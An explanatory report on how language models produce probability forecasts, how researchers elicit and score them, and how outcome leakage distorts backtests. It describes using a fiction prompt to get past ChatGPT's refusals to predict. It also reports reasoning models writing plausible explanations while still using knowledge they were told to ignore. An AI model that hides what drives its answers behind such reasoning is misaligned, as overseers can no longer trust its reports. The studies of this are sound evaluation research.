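# What Language Models Say About the Future, and Whether Their Answers Are Beliefs

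## What happens when a language model is asked about the future

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce forecasts on request, such as the probability that a candidate wins an election or that a company ships a product by autumn. Researchers collect these answers partly to find out how good they are and partly to find out whether they are beliefs, since a program can print a number without believing anything. In this report, a stated forecast is any answer a model produces when asked about an uncertain future event.

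Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked recent models whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base interest rate at 2.50% on July 16, 2026. The question is one of 287 in their benchmark, all of which place the forecaster on July 1, 2026. Each model receives a page of text with background, the rule for settling the question, and instructions to use only what was public before that date and to answer with a probability between 0 and 1 and a short rationale. Without web search, the models put the chance of a hold between 0.60 and 0.83, but the bank raised its rate.

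### From the question to a number

A model handles that page of text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives it as

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The whole answer, rationale included, comes out this way.

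Suppose the answer so far ends in "0." and the score for "7" is one unit higher than the score for "6". At temperature 1, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to write 7 as 6. At temperature 0.5, it is about 7.4 times as likely, and at temperature 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token. The probability that the model writes a particular forecast is easy to confuse with the probability stated in the forecast. A model may have a 30% or a 95% chance of writing "0.7", and in either case the stated forecast is 0.7.

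The scores come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers give the model the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and adjust its internal numbers to make the text that followed more probable. A model with only this training is a base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat it as an estimate of a probability distribution over text. Imitating text can be demanding. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that reads "What is 347 × 28?" and then begins a worked solution. A model needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue that page correctly. A base model given the top half of a newspaper's preview of the Bank of Korea's July meeting will tend to finish it as a newspaper would, and if it is given a thread of gloomy bond traders instead, it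 will tend to add more gloomy posts.

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into one that answers questions. Developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, then adjust the model to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. The model still generates text one token at a time. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, describes Claude Opus 5.5 as the product of both pretraining and post-training.

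Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a number, and the length of that reasoning varies widely. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) gave each of four models roughly 7,000 prompts about cancer trials. Most of the prompts asked for the chance that a trial would be completed, as a whole number from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced about 4,600 tokens per prompt, including reasoning, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced about 230.

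### Why the answer changes from run to run

Because the software draws tokens at random, two runs on the same question can diverge at any point. Kalai and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and getting 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Such widely varying answers suggest that nothing in the model determined the date.

Even at temperature 0, a model's answers to the same question can vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to how busy the provider's servers are. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the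 scores. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such effects are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When "6" and "7" are nearly tied, other customers' requests could therefore change the forecast.

Forecasts can vary only modestly when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five runs of a forecasting system built on GPT-5.4, using 50 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The standard deviation of the forecasts for each question averaged 4.1 percentage points. The system builds each forecast from separately weighed factors, so a model's direct answers may well vary more.

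Text that the user never sees can also affect the answer. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) lists hidden system prompts, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's words, among the factors that determine the distribution of possible answers. Wang and colleagues ran the GPT models through a coding tool that inserts the date of the run, so their input contained both the real date and an instruction to forecast from July 1.

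### Why the future is a useful test

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training text ends. Of the four models that Fezzi tested, Claude Opus 5.5 has the latest published cutoff, June 2026. The cutoff for Gemini 3.6 Flash is March 2026 and for GPT-5.5 the start of December 2025, while DeepSeek publishes no date for its model. A model's knowledge can become less complete and reliable months before its cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training data ran through July 2025, but its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January 2025, presumably because people keep writing about a month long after it ends.

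If a model correctly names the winner of a past election, it may be repeating a sentence from its training text. A model trained only on text written before July 2026 could not do the same for the Bank of Korea's decision on July 16 of that year, unless the outcome reached it by another route, an exception that matters more than it may seem. The scores in Wang and colleagues' benchmark are consistent with this difference, since the best model without search did only a little better than a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question.

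The training text can contain other people's opinions about the event, along with the habits and trends that those opinions rest on. On the Bank of Korea question, the models without search extrapolated from a long series of holds. Another of the benchmark's questions asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. With or without search, the models put the probability between 0.72 and 0.99. When they searched, they found an industry consensus well above the threshold, and in the records that Wang and colleagues checked, the models that also found pessimistic forecasts treated them as remote possibilities. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. The models' answers look very similar to the published forecasts, so although a model asked about the future cannot copy the outcome, it may still be copying other people's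 guesses.

### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and belief

People who call a forecast "good" may have any of several properties in mind, and a forecast can have one without the others.

A forecast is accurate if it is close to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper on grading weather forecasts. The score of a forecast p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A set of forecasts gets the average score, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. On the Bank of Korea question, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.69 without search. With search, they found the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and rising inflation, and none then gave a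 hold more than 0.30. The bank did not hold, so none scored worse than 0.09.

The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 0.9 can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Wang and colleagues say that a forecaster does best by reporting "its actual belief". This is true of forecasters that have beliefs, but a low score doesn't show that a forecaster has them.

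A low Brier score does not establish that the forecaster knew much. If nearly all events of some kind happen, a constant high forecast will do well, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with a base-rate forecast that ignores the content of the question. In Fezzi's main test, 75.4% of 675 trials ran to completion, and a forecaster who said 0.754 every time would have scored 0.185. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse, scoring 0.223. It distinguished the trials reasonably well, ranking a completed trial above a stopped one about 77% of the time. But it answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily.

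DeepSeek lacked calibration there, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives the standard example, that about 70 of 100 events a model puts at 0.7 should occur. Wang and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by probability, taking the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but the average gap was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without any insight. The answer to 62% of the benchmark's questions was yes, so a forecaster who said 0.62 to all of them would have been perfectly calibrated but almost useless.

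There is reason to expect some calibration from pre-training alone. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when it put 70% of its probability on an answer, lowering that confidence would improve its predictions of text, and training tends to make easy improvements like this one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models were well calibrated when giving short answers to factual and mathematical questions, and that post-training by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, disrupted this calibration. The paper measured confidence by how often a model gave the same answer over many samples. Its result does not necessarily apply to a probability that an assistant writes down for an event next month.

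A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, which can be checked before the outcome is known. For example, one of the questions that Wang and colleagues took from Polymarket was whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by September 30, 2026. To be coherent, a model must give a release by December 31 at least as high a probability as a release by September 30, and its probabilities for "released by September 30" and "not released by September 30" must add up to 1. A forecaster can satisfy every such rule and still be badly wrong about the world. People's stated probabilities often break the rules too, as the speaker remarks in Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue about this dispute.

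Calibration and coherence don't show whether a model believes its forecast. A printed table of base rates can have both, though few people would say it has beliefs, and a person can sincerely believe a forecast that has neither. Philosophers disagree about what belief requires, but on most accounts it has to do with how a forecast connects to the rest of what the forecaster says and does. No score on a list of separate questions can measure that connection.

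### Three readings of the answer

Suppose a model has written 0.7 as the probability that the Bank of Korea will hold its interest rate. On the pattern reading, the model wrote that number because human text makes it likely at that point. Commentators expect central banks to keep doing what they have been doing and express this in figures of about that size, and the model has learned to continue in the same way. The character reading starts from Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects and refines a persona, the Assistant, roughly as an author settles on a character. The 0.7 is then this character's answer, and a different character produced by the same model might give a different one. On the belief reading, the number reflects something that works as a belief, in that it would also show up in the model's answers to related questions, shift when relevant evidence arrives, and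 guide what the model does when something depends on the rate. Bryan Wilder, who writes about what he calls "LLM psychology", adds that if there is a belief, its holder might be the base model, the model together with its standing instructions, or the model together with one entire conversation.

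## Ways of drawing a forecast out of a model

All three readings start from the 0.7, but a researcher who asked the same model differently might have gotten 0.95 or 0.3. Researchers call the procedure elicitation, and it includes the wording of the request, the form of the answer, and any arithmetic that turns the answer into a forecast.

### Asking for a number

In most studies, researchers simply ask the model for a forecast. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a one-sentence request for "a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%", followed by the question. Software then extracts the number from the reply. Models sometimes decline to answer, so some prompts require a number regardless. One in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* includes an instruction to give the base rate if the model cannot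 answer. This leaves no gaps in the data, but nobody can tell whether an answer of 0.3 is a considered estimate or a fallback.

The exact wording of a prompt usually has little effect on forecast accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues put 100 questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 38 different wordings. Only two of the 37 variations on the plain request changed accuracy by more than chance could explain, and both made it worse. One was an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability and revises it as evidence comes in. With that instruction, forecasts were an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request, and the Brier score rose by 0.030. Newer models seem equally steady. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) shortened, lengthened and rewrote their prompt in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, and the Brier scores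 of five models, including GPT-5, changed by about 0.01 at most.

In ordinary conversation a model may well answer "unlikely" instead of "20%", and a researcher then has to convert the word into a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models rate eleven such expressions from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions as people do but rated most of them somewhat higher. The widest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, so a researcher who used the human average to convert a model's "possible" could easily get a number 14 points too low. People also disagree about that word, with some taking it to mean almost never and others about half the time.

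### The habit of calling events unlikely

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose pre-training ended in July 2022, on questions from GleanGen, a market inside Google where more than 2,000 employees bet play money on events. For each of the 78 events open on August 1, 2022, the basic prompt gave the model a description, a deadline and the number of days left, and the model produced a percentage. It scored 0.1221, better than the market's 0.1334 (lower is better). Six procedures that were more elaborate, such as breaking the event into steps or arguing both sides first, all did worse than the basic prompt.

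Pratt and colleagues suspected that the basic prompt did well because it produced low numbers and most of the events did not happen. Low forecasts can get a better Brier score than forecasts that distinguish more accurately between events. Suppose that 20 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 0.1 every time scores 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17. Another says 0.6 for every event that happens and 0.45 for every one that doesn't. The second forecaster separates the two groups perfectly but gets a worse (higher) score of 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.2025 = 0.194.

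To check, they scored the two groups of events separately. PaLM 2 did better than the market on events that did not happen, scoring 0.0503 against the market's 0.0901, but worse on events that did, scoring 0.3407 against 0.2592. With the two groups weighted equally, the market came out ahead, at 0.1746 against 0.1955. They also reworded each event as its opposite, changing "Candidate A becomes president" to "Candidate A does not become president". The model gave the original events an average probability of 0.25 and the opposites an average of 0.60. These should add up to 1, but the total is about 0.86.

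The reversal test is convincing evidence that PaLM 2 is biased toward low numbers. Pratt and colleagues attribute its good score to this bias rather than to forecasting ability, which seems too strong. Their scores imply that about a quarter of the 78 events happened, and a forecaster who said 0.25 every time would have scored about 0.19. PaLM 2 did much better than that, so it must have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones to some degree. The equal-weight score is also biased, because it gives the events that happened half of the total weight. This favors forecasters who give higher numbers, such as the market, whose forecasts averaged 0.33.

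Not all models lean the same way. Yang and colleagues asked five later models for the probability of Yes and, separately, the probability of No, then averaged the first with one minus the second. This improved calibration for four of the five, which they take as a sign that models are overconfident toward Yes. The comparison of providers below returns to paired questions about success and failure.

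### Yes or no

A yes/no answer gives less information than a probability. A model that would give an event a probability of 0.2 and one that would give it 0.45 should both answer no, so the answer doesn't distinguish them. A multiple-choice question has the same weakness, because the answer gives only the model's top choice.

Nako and Jatowt (2025), in *Navigating Tomorrow*, compared two yes-or-no questions. The affirmative question is whether an event will happen in a given month, and the likelihood question is whether it is *likely* to. They tested six models on more than 5,000 short event descriptions, half from real news and half invented by Llama 2 7B. The table gives results for three of the models on events after their training cutoffs, with the affirmative wording first. Precision is the share of a model's yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of real events to which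 it said yes.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.660 → 0.687 | 0.718 → 0.711 | 0.617 → 0.642 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.723 → 0.782 | 0.470 → 0.438 | 0.584 → 0.600 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.952 → 0.977 | 0.059 → 0.044 | 0.452 → 0.445 |

The likelihood wording raised precision in five of the six models, but it never improved accuracy by more than 2.5 percentage points. A much larger problem was that four of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, hardly ever answered "yes". Whatever the wording, they identified fewer than one in ten of the real events. Nako and Jatowt blame safety training, which can make "no" the cautious default. The format probably contributes as well, because a detailed event in one particular month is usually improbable, which makes "no" a sensible answer. But the published scores imply that about 58% of the events in this test were real, so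 answering "yes" every time would have been more accurate than any of the four models.

The ranking of the models needs some caution because Llama 2 7B, the most accurate model, also wrote the fake events. The fake events also had dates in early 2023, while most of the real news came after June 2023, which could help a model tell them apart without forecasting.

Asking for an explanation changed the yes-or-no answers. Llama 2 7B went from recognizing 72% of the real events to 92%, while the larger Llama 2 70B went from about 6% to none. The explanation came after the answer, so the request itself must have caused the change.

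### The probabilities of the answer's tokens

The model's token probabilities include those for answers it doesn't give, and some providers let researchers see the highest of them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) takes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and rescales them to add up to 1. If "Yes" has 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other ways of starting the reply, the rescaled probability of "Yes" is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

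Finding the probability of a numerical answer takes more work when a model writes numbers digit by digit. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) multiplies the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" after "2" to get the probability of "23", and counts "2" as a complete answer only if the text ends there. The study had probabilities for only the top five tokens at each position. When the valid answers among those five covered less than 90% of the probability, it excluded the case from any analysis that needed the full distribution.

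The probability that a model writes "Yes" measures how likely it is to give that answer, which is different from its forecast of the event. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, "Yes" is always the best single answer to "Will it happen?" Post-training rewards good answers, so an assistant should put nearly all its probability on "Yes" whether the event's chance is 70% or 95%. A token probability of 0.98 is therefore consistent with a stated forecast of 0.7. A similar sharpening appears when models answer opinion surveys. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that token probabilities tend to concentrate on a few options where people's answers are spread out, and has its models write a percentage for each option instead.

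Some measures are even less directly related to the event's probability. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in a generated answer, so a predictably worded sentence will score high whether it predicts a hold or a rise.

Confidence read from tokens also does not always improve with accuracy. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested small and mostly old models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On yes/no questions, GPT-2 XL was right 67% of the time and OLMo-7B-Instruct 65%, but GPT-2 XL's confidence was further than OLMo's from that of the site's human forecasters.

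Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written "so a hold looks more likely", the next word is hardly in doubt, and its probability mostly reflects the sentence before it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* asks reasoning models for a stated probability instead. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) obtained both stated and token probabilities from GPT-5.2 on 30 difficult science problems and found comparable trends, with more noise and some offset in the token probabilities.

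### Asking many times

A researcher can also put the same question repeatedly and average the forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, explains why this helps. If p varies from run to run around a mean m, and y is the outcome, then

average of (p − y)² = (m − y)² + variance of p

so the mean forecast always scores at least as well as a typical single run. Suppose two runs give 0.5 and 0.9 and the event happens. They score 0.25 and 0.01, which is 0.13 on average, while their mean of 0.7 scores 0.09.

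In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. A drop of that size implies that single forecasts on a question typically differed from their mean by about 10 percentage points. Fezzi found a difference of only about 2 points for a typical cancer trial. The gap may be partly due to web searches turning up different articles in each run. Averaging also cut the squared mismatch between forecasts for an event and for its negation by 76%, which means that much of this inconsistency was noise.

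Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares, and different models share much of their error. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 soccer matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Combining all seven barely improved on the average individual model. An average can also be a forecast the model never gives. In Fezzi's repeated runs, DeepSeek's forecasts for 21% of the trials jumped between 0 and 100, and the mean of those is a moderate forecast.

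Counting a model's yes-or-no answers works less well than averaging its probability estimates. Yang and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of yes answers as the forecast. All five models got worse, with GPT-5's score rising from 0.165 to 0.239 (lower is better). One would expect this if a model says yes nearly every time to an event with a 70% chance. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) shows the same effect outside forecasting. Llama 3.3 70B named only two places when asked 300 times to pick one destination for air travelers, but 35 when asked once for the whole distribution.

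### Measuring how surprising a description is

A base model may not answer a question, but researchers can still use it to measure the surprisal of a sentence someone else has written. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the text, which is the sum of −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens) over its tokens. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit and a token with probability 1/8 adds three. *Introducing talkie*, the announcement of a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930, applies this measure to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. It divides each description's surprisal by its length in bytes so that long descriptions don't count as more surprising just for being long. The next section covers the results, along with other models of this kind.

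The surprisal of a sentence depends on its wording as well as on the event it describes. An unfamiliar name or an odd turn of phrase raises it whatever happened. A fairer test compares two sentences that differ only in the outcome. If the sentence has two bits less surprisal with "held" than with "raised", the model assigns it 2² = 4 times the probability, or 0.8 against 0.2 if those are the only options. The 0.8 is still an estimate of what people write, and people write more about some outcomes than others. One surprising meeting may produce more text than a hundred uneventful ones.

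### A story set after the event

In spring 2023, ChatGPT often refused to make predictions. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, got around this by asking for fiction. The model's training text ended in September 2021, and they asked it about the March 2022 Academy Awards, among other events. One prompt listed the nominees and asked directly which was most likely to win. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. They ran each prompt 100 times.

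With the story, the share of ChatGPT-4's answers that named the real winner rose from 19% to 97% for Best Actor and from 25% to 100% for Best Supporting Actor, though only from 2% to 18% for Best Picture. Much of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer. Of the 26 direct answers that named a single Best Actor, 19 named the winner, Will Smith. Stories also make a model give a definite answer when it is wrong. ChatGPT-3.5 gave the supporting actor's award to J. K. Simmons in 83 of 100 scenes, but he lost. The 100% score for Best Supporting Actor is also flawed, because that list of nominees puts the eventual winner, Troy Kotsur, first, ahead of Ciarán Hinds, while the other lists are in alphabetical order.

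The choice of speaker also affected the forecasts. Pham and Cunningham asked for monthly inflation figures from an unnamed economist in one story and from Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, in another. The figures ChatGPT-4 gave for Powell were closer than the economist's to what consumers had expected at the time, which is consistent with the character reading.

The advantage of stories did not last. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, had 12 newer models write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day of its outcome. On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 did worse than with a direct request, and the score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. These models mostly answered direct questions, so stories were seldom needed to get around refusals. Lu also had to state in the prompt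 that the two experts are never wrong, because some scripts otherwise had them regretting a failed prediction, which made the scripts useless as forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had raised a related worry, that a model may treat any text about the future as fiction, or write it from the standpoint of the present.

### Agents that search and keep notes

An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can search, read the results and decide what to do next. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent built to rewrite a summary of its view at every step. The summary contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The agent submits a forecast after at most ten steps. Murphy calls the summary a "belief state" and the updating "Bayesian-inspired". The model updates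 by reading the last summary and the new search results and then writing the next summary, without using a formula.

Murphy compared agents with and without the summary on 400 questions, using an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50. The summary added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. It also reduced the spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on prediction-market questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. In a further experiment, before each step, Murphy deleted everything except the original instructions, the latest summary, and the latest action with its result. The agent did at least as well, so the summary evidently contained most of what the agent needed.

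The final number depends on the evidence the searches find as well as on the model. For market questions, the prompt in these comparisons included the current market price, and an agent that stays close to the price will look both accurate and steady. The program also limits submitted forecasts to between 0.02 and 0.98, so the agent cannot express greater certainty, however strong its evidence.

### One event, seven results

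The table shows what a single model might return for the Bank of Korea's decision of July 16, 2026. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Method | Possible result for "the bank holds its rate" |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.72 |
| Yes/no question | Yes |
| Token probabilities | "Yes" 0.93, "No" 0.04, rescaled to 0.96 |
| Ten runs, averaged | Between 0.62 and 0.80, mean 0.71 |
| Surprisal | "Held" two bits cheaper than "raised", or 0.80 |
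| Story | The governor announces a hold in 88 of 100 scenes |
| Agent with search | 0.70 at first, 0.25 after reading of a split vote and rising inflation |

The first six results could all come from a model in one unchanging state. The 0.96 and the 0.72 differ because they measure different things, while the agent's 0.25 differs because the agent has read the news.

### Is there a settled view behind the answer?

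A model with a settled view holds it before being asked, and the view shapes its answer however the question is worded. A direct request can report such a view, but a number made up on the spot looks the same. Asking repeatedly helps tell the two apart, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 kept changing its answer about the birthday. Varying answers are stronger evidence against a settled view than consistent answers are for one, because consistency can also come from a habit of answering. PaLM 2 leaned toward low numbers across 78 events because of such a habit, not because of a view about any of them. Repeating the original question won't expose a habit like that, but asking about the opposite event will.

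A yes-or-no answer shows at most whether the model considers an event more or less likely than not, and it doesn't show even that if caution makes "no" the default. The token probabilities behind the answer can show that "yes" and "no" were nearly tied, but not how likely the model would rate the event. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text, comes closest to capturing what a base model learned from its training text. But the model asserts nothing when a researcher scores a sentence, so low surprisal can reflect common phrasing as easily as an expectation. When a model writes a story, it is hard to tell whether the ending came from a forecast or from the demands of the plot.

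Murphy's agent has the best claim to a view that affects what it does, since each summary guides the next search and the final number. But that view is in the notes, which last only as long as the run. On one question without a market price to rely on, five runs all started at 0.5 and drifted apart as they found different articles, ending with a spread of about 20 percentage points. If the runs had beliefs, each had its own, and the model they shared did not determine what it would be.

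## Leaked answers and models trained only on old text

When a model forecasts an event that has already happened, its answer may only be a memory of the outcome. This problem is common because researchers usually backtest models instead of waiting for events to happen. In a backtest, they take a question whose outcome is already public and ask the model to answer it as of an earlier date. This takes hours, while a real forecast might take a year to check, but it only works if no information from after that date reaches the model.

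### How outcomes reach a forecaster

The usual safeguard against leaked answers is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Some dates cover only pre-training, and the examples used in post-training can be more recent. They asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, which became public only on November 8. They add that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. A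 provider's hidden instructions to the model can also reveal later events. The Claude app's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Search makes leakage harder to prevent. Engines such as Google can limit results to pages from before a given date, but pages often change after publication and keep the old date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January through September 2024, returned a page dated January 14 that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Results can leak information even when the pages are correctly dated, because the engine ranks old pages using present-day knowledge of what turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute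 of Virology, which the pandemic later made famous.

The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher reuses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have an answer by 2025 only if the answer is no. A model that detects it is in a backtest can infer this without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another.

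Questions that researchers write afterward from news reports have a different flaw. The reports cover what happened more than what didn't, and their odd details end up in the questions. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. On one dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

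### Telling a model to forget

Researchers who want to use older questions often tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models more than 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 resolved before April 2024, the earliest model cutoff, so every model could have read the outcome. The other 276 or so resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so none could have. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked and the two groups of questions were equally hard, models given the instruction would score about the same on both groups.

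The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. The published figures imply that the gap fell from roughly 0.14 to 0.07, with the models still doing better on the questions they were supposed to know nothing about. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress.

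Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have exposed the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, an automated check found no references to later events in more than 98% of the explanations, yet the gap remained. The three models trained specifically to reason referred to later events slightly less often than the other six but had a larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067. Li and colleagues think this training rewards both correct answers and explanations that appear to follow instructions, so the models learn to write plausible reasoning for an answer they already have. The reasoning models may also remember more, and the comparison can't distinguish these two possibilities.

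A gap could also appear if the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this using early forecasts by people on Metaculus, who scored nearly the same on both groups (0.232 on the first and 0.243 on the second). But those people had that week's news, whereas a model that obeyed the instruction would be forecasting at most 16 months ahead for the first group and more than two years ahead for the second. The model should therefore do worse on the second group even without leakage.

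Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this difficulty. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covers those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text stops in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have read about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23. Each model's score also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff. These results are the study's best evidence of leakage, though they cover only two of the nine models.

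The individual cases that Li and colleagues present are less convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.04 to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. They treat this as a sign of hidden knowledge, but a forecaster without such knowledge could easily have given the same number. A better example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave a probability of 1.00 that a new country would join NATO in 2023, with the explanation that Turkey's and Hungary's parliaments had already ratified.

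### Changing only the date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) looks for leakage without having to know how hard a question is. The prompt gives a model three US statistics (the Federal Reserve's interest rate, inflation and economic growth) and asks it to forecast one of them a year ahead. One version gives today's date as May 15, 2005, and forbids the model to use any knowledge from after May 15, 2002. The other has the same statistics and the same ban but gives the date as February 15, 2030. If the model ignored everything after May 2002, the stated date should make no difference, and both prompts should produce the same spread of forecasts.

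Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025 with Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, drawing 100 forecasts from each prompt. They compared each pair of sets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F₁(x) is the share of forecasts at or below x with the real date and F₂(x) is the share with the fake one. If 80% of the real-date forecasts put the interest rate at 1% or less and only 30% of the fake-date forecasts did, D would be at least 0.5. To find out how often chance produces a difference that large, they shuffled the 200 forecasts into two random groups 10,000 times. All three models failed the test for all three statistics, even after a correction for testing 80 dates.

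The differences were especially noticeable around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower values than they did with the fake date. With the fake date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. DeepSeek's explanations often cited the low interest rate as a sign of weakness, which is plausible economics, but it didn't draw the same conclusion from the same rate when the date was in 2030.

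Any newspaper reader could have recognized a recession in November 2008 without knowing the future, but recognizing one still broke the instruction to use nothing from after November 2005. A second version of the test bans only information from after the forecast date, and one of Qwen3's answers clearly used such information. Forecasting inflation as of August 2008, it cited the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

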